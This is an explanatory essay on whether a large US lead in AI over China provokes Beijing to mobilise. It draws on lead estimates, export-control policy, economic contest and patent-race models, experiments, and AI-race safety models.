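# Does a large lead in AI provoke rivals to accelerate, and would a modest lead avoid it?

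## What is the argument that a large lead provokes a rival?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and American companies have been ahead throughout the current wave of progress. Many American officials and AI companies want the largest lead they can get. Others worry that a large lead will frighten the country behind into a national effort it would not otherwise have made, speeding up the race. Some strategists conclude that the United States should keep only a modest lead.

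The *lead* is how far the AI of one side, the *leader*, is ahead of the AI of the other, the *laggard*. It is usually given in months between equally capable models. The *provocation argument* is the claim that a larger lead makes the laggard commit more effort, so a modest lead would draw a weaker response. The predicted response is *mobilisation*, in which a government shifts money, people and authority to one goal, beyond what firms would do by themselves.

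### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American ones, and their Chinese challengers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Developers train such a model by running it through enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power needed to train a model and then run it for users is called *compute*.

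Almost everything an AI developer wants to do depends on compute. A company with more of it can train bigger models, answer more customers and run more experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together. A developer short of compute can try to invent better methods, copy the methods of others, or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (often called distillation). Epoch AI judges that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap severalfold, but that all three together probably don't close it. Using the leader's models, methods and published results to progress more cheaply is called *drafting*, after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream.

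Chips are also an input that a government can withhold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 through *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling chips or chipmaking equipment to a foreign country. Withholding chips in this way is *denial*, which is different from being ahead. A country can sell its chips or withhold them whether its lead is two months or two years.

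### How far ahead the United States is

A lead in AI is usually measured in time. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates at which American and Chinese models reach the same level. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

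DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how the calculation works. It came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6, almost exactly what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored eight months earlier, at the end of March. The gap in scores gives the same answer. Google's newest model by then, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, which was 9.4 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024. At that rate, a rise of 9.4 points takes eight months.

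This estimate is less precise than it looks, though. The error band around DeepSeek's score is about six points wide, which is equivalent to five months of frontier progress. The gap also depends on when models are released. Alibaba's Qwen3 had already matched that Google score in July, only four months late, but Moonshot's and DeepSeek's autumn releases failed to improve on it while the American frontier kept climbing. The "seven months" lead is an average over these swings.

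It is also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the laggard improves as fast as the leader did. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year. A laggard still improving at that rate would need about nineteen months to gain the 9.4 points that the leader gained in eight months.

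Most estimates from 2026 fall within a few months of Epoch's average, but they disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Dan Wang gave the same range in November in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, found that the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind the American frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But in late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected that the gap might grow to as much as nine months.

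How large a lead appears also depends on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it presented the model as a match for the best American ones. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Froman (2026) noted in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint American and British government assessment placed Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

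A lead can look much smaller as a percentage than in months. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, a figure that Wilkins (2026) quoted in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". On Epoch's index, DeepSeek was eight months behind in December 2025, but its score was only 6 percent below Google's. An American official who reads that the gap is seven months is therefore likely to think the lead large, while a Chinese official who reads that it is 3 percent is not, even though both figures may describe much the same models.

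#### Compute ratios

A second way to measure the lead is to compare inputs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk set out the reasoning in December 2026. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, a 16-fold advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about half that. IFP attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, likens the effect of distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

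Those figures are consistent with each doubling of the difference in compute being worth a little over three months, and each fourfold difference about six and a half, which makes a sixteenfold difference worth about 13. Because the relation is logarithmic, very large differences in chips produce fairly small differences in time. In a report of August 2026, IFP itself expected that raising the American advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold would add only "several months".

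Estimates of the compute advantage vary widely. That August report put it at about tenfold and the resulting lead at eight months. It put the advantage in producing AI computing power at 50 to 100 times, which is much higher because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent chips that they can't make. The Hoover Institution essay gives the United States about seven times China's compute capacity. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, since a national total includes every chip in the country and a comparison of leading labs does not. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues for comparing single projects. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so a country that pooled its chips could do much better than you would expect from its national total.

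A lead can also be large in compute but small in model quality. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, argued in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025) that chip restrictions limit a whole AI ecosystem more than any one training run. China may therefore release a model that appears to match the best American one while having far less capacity to run it for millions of users or to test new ideas.

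#### Models the public hasn't seen

Comparisons by release date overlook models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before release, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. One ChinaTalk writer personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead. Unreleased models make the true lead larger, but a government can only be alarmed by what it knows or suspects. Unless Chinese intelligence has good information about American labs' unreleased models, the lead that could provoke Beijing is closer to the one measured by release dates.

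All of these measures also treat AI capability as one quantity. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a country may lead in benchmark scores but trail in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in its factories and hospitals. On this view, a gap matters when it makes a concrete difference in what one side can do to the other. By that standard, a gap in offensive cyber capability might alarm a rival far more than a wider gap in mathematics.

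### Two policies on the size of a lead

American policy has taken both sides of this question, first on chips and later on AI models. For a long time, the government set export controls on a "sliding scale". It aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, and allowed more advanced exports as American technology improved. This policy let both sides advance while keeping the gap between them fixed.

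Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said on 16 September 2022 that that approach no longer fitted the strategic environment. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology summit, he said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies on which many others depend, including the most advanced processors and memory. Citing the use of export controls against Russia that year, he also described them as a tool that could penalize adversaries and even wear down their military capabilities over time. The speech therefore combined two aims, keeping the largest possible lead and actively denying technology to adversaries. The controls on chips for China followed three weeks later.

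In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that American policy had long assumed that China was running the same race a few steps behind, dependent on Western technology, and that the American lead was durable and perhaps self-sustaining. If a lead sustains itself, there is little reason to maximise it. By this account, the old policy rested on confidence in the American lead and had little to do with fear of provoking China.

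The sliding scale has since returned to the debate, again for reasons other than provocation. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), calls the 2022 position the "Sullivan Doctrine" and sees discussion moving away from it in the dispute over whether Nvidia may sell China its H20 and H200 chips. Triolo favours a clearer scale based on chip performance, because it would keep American firms in the Chinese market, where they can see what is happening, while still protecting the frontier. By contrast, IFP wants to extend the lead, to more than two years in the best case, to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. Anthropic has also argued that a commanding lead is better than a neck-and-neck race.

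The sliding scale is the closest the United States has come to running a modest-lead policy, but its record is not a simple test of the provocation argument. The policy defined the lead in terms of chips, which translate only loosely into AI capability.

### The six premises

Set out in full, the provocation argument needs six things to be true.

1. **The rival sees the lead.** The laggard's government knows that it is behind and has some idea by how much.
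2. **A larger lead looks more threatening.** Being two years behind alarms that government more than being six months behind.
3. **The rival has unused capacity to mobilise.** It could be doing much more than it is doing now.
4. **The response depends on the size of the lead,** and not on something that tends to accompany a large lead.
5. **A modest lead stays below the level that alarms.** There is some distance at which the leader is still safely ahead and the laggard still calm.
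6. **The leader can hold its lead there.** It can measure the distance and adjust it.

The first four together amount to the prediction that a rival tries harder the further behind it is. The advice to keep the lead modest also requires the remaining two, and one can accept the prediction without accepting them. If effort rises smoothly with distance, a smaller lead somewhat weakens the response but never avoids it, and the leader has to weigh that gain against the value of the lost months. If there is a threshold instead, whether a modest lead avoids the response depends on where that threshold is, and if it is three months, the United States crossed it long ago.

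A frightened government can accelerate only if it has unused capacity. China may have some. American private investment in AI came to $258.9 billion in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures that Wilkins reports, and the Chinese state could fill part of that gap. It could also push its companies to pool their chips, which is how AI Futures Project thinks China might catch up. But extra money does little to increase a country's chip supply when it can't buy the machines that make the best chips, so the government might spend a great deal and gain little speed.

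A leader would struggle to keep its lead at a chosen size, such as six months, because estimates of the gap have errors of several months and the gap itself varies between four and fourteen months.

The argument depends most on its premise about size, because three other things usually come with a large lead and any of them could be what provokes the rival. The leader may be restricting the rival's access to technology. It may show hostile intent, through threats or talk of using AI to dominate. Or it may have just proved that a technology works. If the restrictions provoke the rival, the leader could relax its export controls and keep its lead. If hostile talk does, the leader could change its tone. But if the proof does, a modest lead would not help, because a country three months ahead shows that the technology works just as a country two years ahead does.

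### Who makes the argument

People more often imply this argument or attribute it to someone else than defend it step by step. The works closest to it each assert some of the six premises, and they differ on what provokes the rival.

*'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, makes a similar argument against those who want America to race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Gwern grants that the United States would probably get there first, perhaps by a year or at most two, because only it would be racing. But once it shows off its AGI, other countries learn that it can be done and, increasingly, how. They can borrow, steal or imitate, and they feel that they must do so before it is too late. In Gwern's scenario, Xi Jinping sees how big a mistake it was not to race, declares a national emergency, and sets China racing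 towards an AGI of its own within a year. Gwern cites the precedent of the atomic bomb, whose existence made every other power, above all the Soviet Union, want one.

Unused capacity is central to Gwern's story. China is barely trying at first, then tries very hard once it has proof. The sequence doesn't depend on whether the winner is four months ahead or twenty. Gwern also doesn't recommend a modest lead, but asks racers to say what they would do with their year of supremacy, and suggests that after 1945 America would have been better off never having put itself in that position.

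Something similar happens among companies on a small scale. Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough shows others that something is possible and they work hard to reproduce it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several labs had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Not all of these labs had been far behind to begin with, and they now knew which approach to pursue.

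Bauschard's argument depends more on the size of the lead. The essay replies to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who treats the American lead as a cushion that gives room to slow down. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" to China, and would have democracies keep enough capability to deter and defend themselves, which is at least similar to a modest lead. However, Bauschard mostly fears a move against Taiwan or an attempt to disrupt the American programme. These are forms of *preventive action*, sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong, and a laggard might choose them because it had given up hope of catching up by its own efforts.

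Writers on chip policy make the claim more often and more confidently, but they apply it to denying China chips. Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), quotes Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead and answers that cutting off chips "only invigorates Beijing's efforts" to make its own. Baums explains that Chinese technology companies had preferred foreign chips because they were better and cheaper, and the controls took that choice away. Triolo likewise holds that the restrictions sped up Chinese investment. Neither account depends on Beijing feeling far behind in AI. A chip embargo by a country with no lead in AI models would give Chinese firms the same reason to buy domestic chips.

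Sullivan has not accepted that a contest for the largest lead must get out of control. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the policy in the later Biden years was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition through intensive diplomacy, and he thought this approach could survive even very powerful AI. On that view, the danger comes from how the leading country behaves towards its rival, and a large lead can be safe if the two governments keep talking.

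## Does a competitor that is far behind try harder or give up?

Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly with companies in mind. They model a *contest*, in which rivals spend money or effort on a prize that not all of them can win, such as a patent, a promotion or first place in a horse race. Most of their models predict that a competitor far behind will cut back, contrary to the argument that a large lead provokes rivals to accelerate. The competitor will probably lose whatever it does, so it gains little from extra effort. The leader is then under less pressure and can cut back too. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. Chowdhury, Esteve‐González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, survey this work and report that unequal ability often leads to low effort, which is one reason organisers try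 to even up the odds.

If rival countries try hardest when the gap is small, a modest lead is a poor way to calm them.

### Patent races

The best-known models of racing concern patents, where the first inventor takes nearly everything. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that whether two companies race hard for a patent or one gives up depends on whether the follower can *leapfrog*, meaning overtake the leader in accumulated know-how.

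In the first model, two companies research at the same fixed pace, but one started slightly earlier, so the other can't catch up in experience. The longer a company has been researching, the better its chance of making the discovery on any given day. The patent is worth enough to cover one company's research costs but not both companies'. Under these conditions the later starter drops out at once, however short the other's head start, even though it might have won the patent by luck.

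The reasoning works backwards from later in the race. If both companies continue, the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. It will never quit after that, so the follower would have to. The follower foresees this and quits now to save its money.

The second model splits the research into two stages. A follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader, which puts the follower ahead and can make the former leader quit. The hope of such a breakthrough can keep a follower in the race, at least for a while.

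In the third model, the companies work in rounds and see each other's progress one round late. In each round a company can rest, advance one step cheaply, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. What it does depends on the gap:

- **Level.** Both companies sprint, provided the finish is not too far away.
- **One step apart.** The follower randomises between quitting and sprinting, and the leader between the cheap pace and the sprint. Neither can be predictable. If the leader always took the cheap pace, the follower would sprint and catch up, and if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the sprinting would be wasted.
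- **Two or more steps apart.** The follower quits, and the leader continues at the cheap pace.

A more valuable patent makes the companies compete harder when they are level or one step apart. It has no effect once the gap is two steps, because the follower can't win.

A step in this model measures secrecy as well as distance. The follower stays in the race only if it can close the gap before the leader notices and responds. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the delay in seeing a rival's progress, the largest gap at which the follower still competes also halves. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to end the race. By that standard, a seven-month lead in AI could be large or small, depending on how well American labs can see what Chinese labs are doing.

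Other models of the period let companies vary their effort rather than only race or quit, but reach a similar result. Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro, in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), found that both companies increase their research if the follower catches up.

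These models support the people who want the largest possible lead. A wide gap discourages the laggard and lets the leader slow down, which is how they hope a lead would buy time for safety work. But there is an exception that matters for countries. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which presents an earlier model, showed that who wins depends partly on how much each side values the prize. Being ahead is only one of several advantages, so a follower that wants the prize much more may be the one that stays in.

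### The reward for drawing level

Philippe Aghion and various co-authors have modelled industries in which companies advance one step at a time and innovation never stops, whereas a patent race ends when somebody wins. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) sets out a simple version and then tests it in the laboratory. Each industry has two companies, either level or one step apart. Each company chooses how much to spend on research, and the cost rises with the square of its expected rate of advance.

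With costs of that shape, a company's optimal effort is proportional to what the next step is worth to it. For a company level with its rival, the next step is worth the value of being ahead minus the value of being level. For a laggard, it is worth the value of being level minus the value of being behind.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that being ahead is worth 100, being level 40 and being behind 10. A level company would gain 60 by pulling ahead and a laggard would gain 30 by catching up, and each company's effort is proportional to its gain. Now suppose level companies compete more fiercely and undercut each other's prices, so that being level is worth only 20. If the other two values stay the same, the level company tries harder, because it would gain 80 by escaping the price war. The laggard tries less hard, because catching up would put it in the price war and gain it only 10.

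This contrast lies behind the "inverted U" that Aghion and four co-authors described in 2005. As competition increases from a low level, innovation first rises and then falls. When competition is mild, the companies in many industries are level, and more competition spurs both to innovate. When it is fierce, one company in a level pair soon pulls ahead, so more industries consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard. The curve shows how innovation varies with the intensity of competition, not with the size of the lead, so it isn't evidence for a modest lead.

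The curve rests on a more useful idea, that a laggard's effort depends on how much it would gain by catching up. For companies in a price war, that gain may be small. For a government that thinks being behind exposes it to coercion and catching up would make it safe, the gain is very large, and the same equation predicts that it will try hard.

The model also gives the laggard some chance of moving up a step by copying, even if it spends nothing. The equations imply that easier copying reduces what the laggard spends on its own research, since it will probably catch up anyway. A leader that makes copying harder would therefore slow its rival down but also lead it to spend more on research.

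### A worked example

The numbers in this example are chosen to illustrate how the two effects work against each other. Suppose the leader spends x and the laggard spends y. The leader wins with probability ax/(ax + y), where a is the leader's advantage. If a is 4, each dollar the leader spends counts as much as four of the laggard's. The prize is worth V to both sides.

Each side keeps spending until its last dollar adds one dollar to its expected prize. For the leader this means aVy/(ax + y)² = 1, and for the laggard aVx/(ax + y)² = 1. Both can hold only if x and y are equal, so each side spends aV/(1 + a)². That is 0.25V at a = 1, 0.16V at a = 4 and 0.09V at a = 9. The last column of the table shows how much more the laggard would have to value the prize to keep spending $25 billion.

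| Leader's advantage (a) | Leader's chance of winning, equal stakes | Each side's spending if V is $100 billion | Laggard's stake needed to restore $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| 2 | 67% | $22 billion | $109 billion |
| 4 | 80% | $16 billion | $133 billion |
| 9 | 90% | $9 billion | $180 billion |

When both competitors have equal stakes, the one that is far behind spends less, which is called the discouragement effect. The effect is weak when the lead is small. Doubling the leader's advantage from 1 to 2 lowers the laggard's spending by only 11 percent, so a Chinese official who believes the gap is 3 percent has almost no reason to be discouraged.

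If the laggard cares more than the leader does, so that its stake is r times V, the same steps give its spending as ar²V/(a + r)². This equals the original 0.25V when r = a/(2√a − 1), which is 1.33 at a = 4 and 1.8 at a = 9. So when the leader becomes four times as effective, the laggard spends more than before only if its stake rises by more than a third.

Whether a larger lead provokes or discourages the laggard therefore depends on how fast the laggard's stake grows with the lead. In this example, the laggard's effort always increases if its stake rises even half as fast as the advantage, in percentage terms. If the stake doubles while the advantage quadruples, for instance, the laggard's spending rises from $25 billion to $44 billion.

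#### Other forms of contest

The result also depends on the formula for winning. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) reviewed the standard models in which each side chooses its effort once, and concluded that the discouragement effect "has no robust theoretical foundation" in such contests. The formula above, with equal stakes, is one of their examples. They call it a "knife-edge case" because the two sides always put in equal effort, and they know of no other widely used model that behaves this way except a close relative.

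Their complaint is mainly about total effort, however, while the provocation argument is about the laggard's effort. Their introduction gives an example in which inequality raises total effort slightly even though the laggard cuts back. If each side would spend 1 when evenly matched, a 10 percent advantage raises the leader's effort to 1.10 and lowers the laggard's to 0.91.

Two other contests in their catalogue are harder to reconcile with the usual account. In one, the lead is a head start that counts as effort already made. The laggard makes the same effort however large the head start is, and only the leader reduces its effort. In the other, a stronger winner leaves the loser worse off, but the odds of winning depend only on effort. Both sides try harder when either gets stronger, which is fairly close to a mathematical version of the provocation argument.

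It isn't obvious which contest AI resembles. A stock of chips and trained models looks like a head start. AI that makes its owner's researchers more productive looks more like the multiplier in the worked example, and should discourage a rival more than a head start would. AI that could disarm or coerce the loser resembles the contest in which a strong winner is dangerous.

### Laboratory races

Experimenters have had people compete in races like these for small sums of real money. The subjects' effort mostly changes in the direction the theory predicts, but much less sharply. Followers usually cut back, but few quit outright.

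The least favourable result for the theory came from an early experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002). It tested the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers, in which competitors invest over several stages and luck affects their progress. Leaders did not invest more than followers, as long as the followers were not far behind. The gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicted, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors did invest more near the end of the race, but this may only reflect a general tendency Zizzo saw for people to invest more as they progressed. He concluded that the evidence gave the model only limited support.

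Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found more discouragement. They had 94 people in Montreal compete in 470 two-person races, using a version of the third model from Fudenberg and colleagues. The first player to reach 16 points won the prize. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and an effort of 2 cost four times as much as an effort of 1. If both players made some effort, each also gained a point from the other's work. Some pairs started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

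Players averaged an effort of about 1.7 when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. The theory predicts that a follower two or more points behind will stop completely, and that the leader will then drop to an effort of 1, so both sides kept up their effort for longer than predicted. This rarely helped the followers much, since players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

Followers gave up more readily once they had some practice. In the races with a long way to go, they averaged 1.10 if those races came first in the session and 0.59 if those races came second. This is a reason to be careful in applying the theory to governments, because a government gets only one attempt at a race like the one in AI, and its leaders may behave more like the beginners, who kept trying.

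Followers also tried harder after rounds in which they had learned from their rival. However, they could learn only if they were already trying, so this may just mean that people who are trying tend to keep trying.

#### Competition and the laggard's reward

In an experiment published in 2018, Aghion and colleagues tested the ladder model by pairing students in Zurich as rival companies. Each student could buy up to an 80 percent chance of innovating, at a rapidly rising cost. A student who was ahead earned 200 points a round, and one who was behind earned nothing. Students who were level earned 100 points each in the "no competition" condition and nothing in the "full competition" condition. Students who were behind also received a free 30 percent chance of moving up, to represent copying.

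In the main test, 86 students chose how much to invest when they were behind a rival and when they were level with one. When they were level, full competition raised their investment by 35 percent in games likely to be long and 28 percent in games likely to be short. When they were behind, it cut their investment by about 20 percent in the likely long games and 42 percent in the likely short ones.

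These results show how laggards respond to the rewards for catching up, but not how they respond to a larger lead, because the lead was always one step. They do suggest that being behind isn't discouraging in itself. The reported percentages imply that when level students shared the profits, laggards bought a 26 to 30 percent chance of innovating, at least as high as level students did. When drawing level paid nothing, laggards bought a chance of only about 15 to 24 percent, far lower than level students did.

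A competitor that is behind may also have less reason to catch up in a short game than in a long one, because once it draws level it has little time left to take the lead. Similarly, a government that expects AI to settle the contest within a year or two might see less point in catching up than one that expects decades of rivalry.

A second experiment followed 118 students over 50 rounds. With more competition, paired companies were level less often, but the leader still ended up higher on the ladder, at step 13.5 on average instead of 11.7. Competition produced both wider gaps and faster progress, so a wide gap does not guarantee that progress will be slow.

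Falling behind can change how much risk a competitor takes as well as how hard it tries. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players who were behind in an AI-themed race chose the faster, riskier option more often. A discouraged competitor might therefore put in less effort but take more risks.

### Sports and real patents

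The most famous evidence that being behind makes people try harder comes from basketball. Berger and Pope analysed more than 18,000 professional games in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?* (2011). Teams ahead at half-time usually win, but teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead, and about six percentage points more often than expected. They attributed this to motivation.

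Berger and Pope's finding that being slightly behind makes a team more likely to win has not replicated well. In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2021) looked for the effect in large samples of Australian football, American football and rugby matches, and found none. In basketball, they found it only in NBA games from the period Berger and Pope had studied, and not in NBA games from other years, college basketball or the women's professional league. When they pooled the results across sports, they could not reject the possibility that being slightly behind has no effect on winning.

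Even if the original result had held up, it would have done little to support the provocation argument, which depends on large leads provoking a rival more than modest ones do. A team one point down at half-time is practically level, so an effect confined to such small deficits would mean that a modest lead provokes the rival.

Horse racing fits the standard theory better. Lynch (2005), in *The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments*, studied Arabian horse races and used the horses' times to measure the jockeys' effort. Horses ran faster in the second half when their nearest competitor was close, and also when losing a place would cost more prize money. The first finding matches the discouragement effect, because it means that horses ran slower when their nearest competitor was further away.

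Studies of how competitors respond to facing a "superstar" have found mixed results. Drugov and Ryvkin list research that found the other competitors performed worse in golf and chess, but better in sprinting, other track and field events and swimming. One possible reason is that runners and swimmers value a fast time, such as a personal best, even if they don't win. If so, people still try hard against a leader they can't beat when second place or a better performance is worth having.

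Real patent races also provide some evidence. According to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), companies that lose a race do less follow-on work and have to "invent around" the winner's patent, while the winners continue their research. The losers do less partly because the patent legally bars them from using what the winner found, whereas no patent stops a Chinese company from building a model as good as an American one once it knows how.

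### How countries differ from companies

Companies in these models quit because they lose nothing by quitting. A company that gives up on a patent stops spending and puts its money into something else. A country that abandons a technology still has to compete with its rival and live with whatever the winner does afterwards.

The fear of a terrible loss isn't enough to make a country keep trying. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower two steps behind can't win, so spending more would be a waste however bad losing was. The country also needs to gain something from its effort even if it doesn't win, and in AI it probably does. A government whose models are a year behind can still use them to defend its networks, run its factories and equip its army, and it is better off a year behind than three. The usual reason for giving up, that second place is worth nothing, applies much less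 to a country than to a company chasing a patent.

Countries may also have unused capacity. A company in these models has already worked out how much to spend, so news of a larger lead can change its effort only by changing the odds or the prize. A government, however, may not have taken the subject seriously at all. In the worked example, suppose the leader has an advantage of 2 and values the prize, V, at $100 billion, while a complacent laggard values it at half that. The laggard spends $8 billion. If a breakthrough then doubles the leader's advantage to 4, and the laggard realises that the prize is worth the full $100 billion, the laggard doubles its spending to $16 billion.

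The breakthrough made the laggard spend more, and the larger lead partly offset that increase, although an observer would conclude that the larger lead had provoked the laggard. If the same breakthrough had alerted the laggard while the leader's advantage stayed at 2, the laggard would have spent $22 billion. If China's government is complacent about AI and a demonstration would alert it, as Gwern expects, it would respond more strongly to a leader that is only modestly ahead at the time.

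The third difference is that losing might threaten a country's survival, or at least its government's. This threat raises the stakes, and it is the most common reason for expecting a frightened response. But the provocation argument works only if the stakes rise with the size of the lead. If Beijing thinks that losing by six months would be as disastrous as losing by two years, a lead longer than six months doesn't raise the stakes. It only lowers Beijing's chance of success, so the theory predicts less effort.

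The argument is much stronger if the danger changes at a particular lead. For example, Beijing might believe that its armed forces could still deter an America six months ahead but not one two years ahead. Its stake would then jump somewhere between those two leads, and in the worked example even a fairly small jump would outweigh the discouragement of being behind. Neither Aghion and colleagues nor Kassab and Xie can say how likely such a jump is, because they fixed the prizes before their races began and no competitor had anything to fear from a strong winner.

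## What do models and experiments on AI races say about the size of the lead?

A competitor in an AI race can speed up by spending more, as in the contests that economists study, or by skipping safety work. Researchers who model AI races have mostly studied skipped safety work, because a disaster caused by a careless winner could harm everyone, including the loser. Their models are more useful for predicting how reckless a laggard will be than whether its government will mobilise.

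In most of these models, the race is most dangerous when the competitors are close, and a large lead makes it safer. The two partial exceptions are that a hostile laggard that still has a real chance of winning may gamble, and that some bargains between leader and laggard hold only if the gap is moderate.

### How a lead allows more safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

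A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's *enmity*. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e, but if it were any safer, the laggard would undercut it and win.

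In this model, a larger lead makes disaster less likely until the lead equals the enmity, after which increasing it makes no difference. A lead of 1 is as big as the advantage a team would get by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 lowers that chance to 50 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent for a lead of 0.2 and zero for a lead of 0.5.

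This is a good argument for a large lead if you worry about accidents, but it doesn't test whether a large lead provokes rivals. Competitors in the model can't increase their capability by spending more, so a rival alarmed at falling behind can't respond that way.

#### Knowing the rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one case of their model, two teams have an enmity of 1, and differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know everything. Teams that learn they are close cut their precautions, and this outweighs the extra care of leaders who learn they are far ahead.

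Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a more hopeful result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, too, states drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. But the second effect is usually larger, so a race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. The exception is a race in which a small lead in performance nearly decides who wins. The earlier model is an extreme case of this exception, because the highest score always wins.

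A government's beliefs about the gap matter as much as the actual gap. A government that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead could often make the race safer by letting its rival see how far ahead it is.

This result is nearly the opposite of the provocation argument, in which rivals accelerate because they see the lead. The models can produce it because their competitors already know what the prize is worth, so no demonstration can make a complacent competitor try harder.

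### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the strongest theoretical reason to worry about a large lead. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable or only moderately hostile will usually hold back from using a risky technology, but one that is both highly hostile and fairly capable will cut corners to gamble for the advantage.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, moving from level 1 to level 3 at random times. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying the most powerful version it can build makes a state more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that has reached level 3 can deploy safely. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's utility by e, which again measures enmity and is always less than 1.

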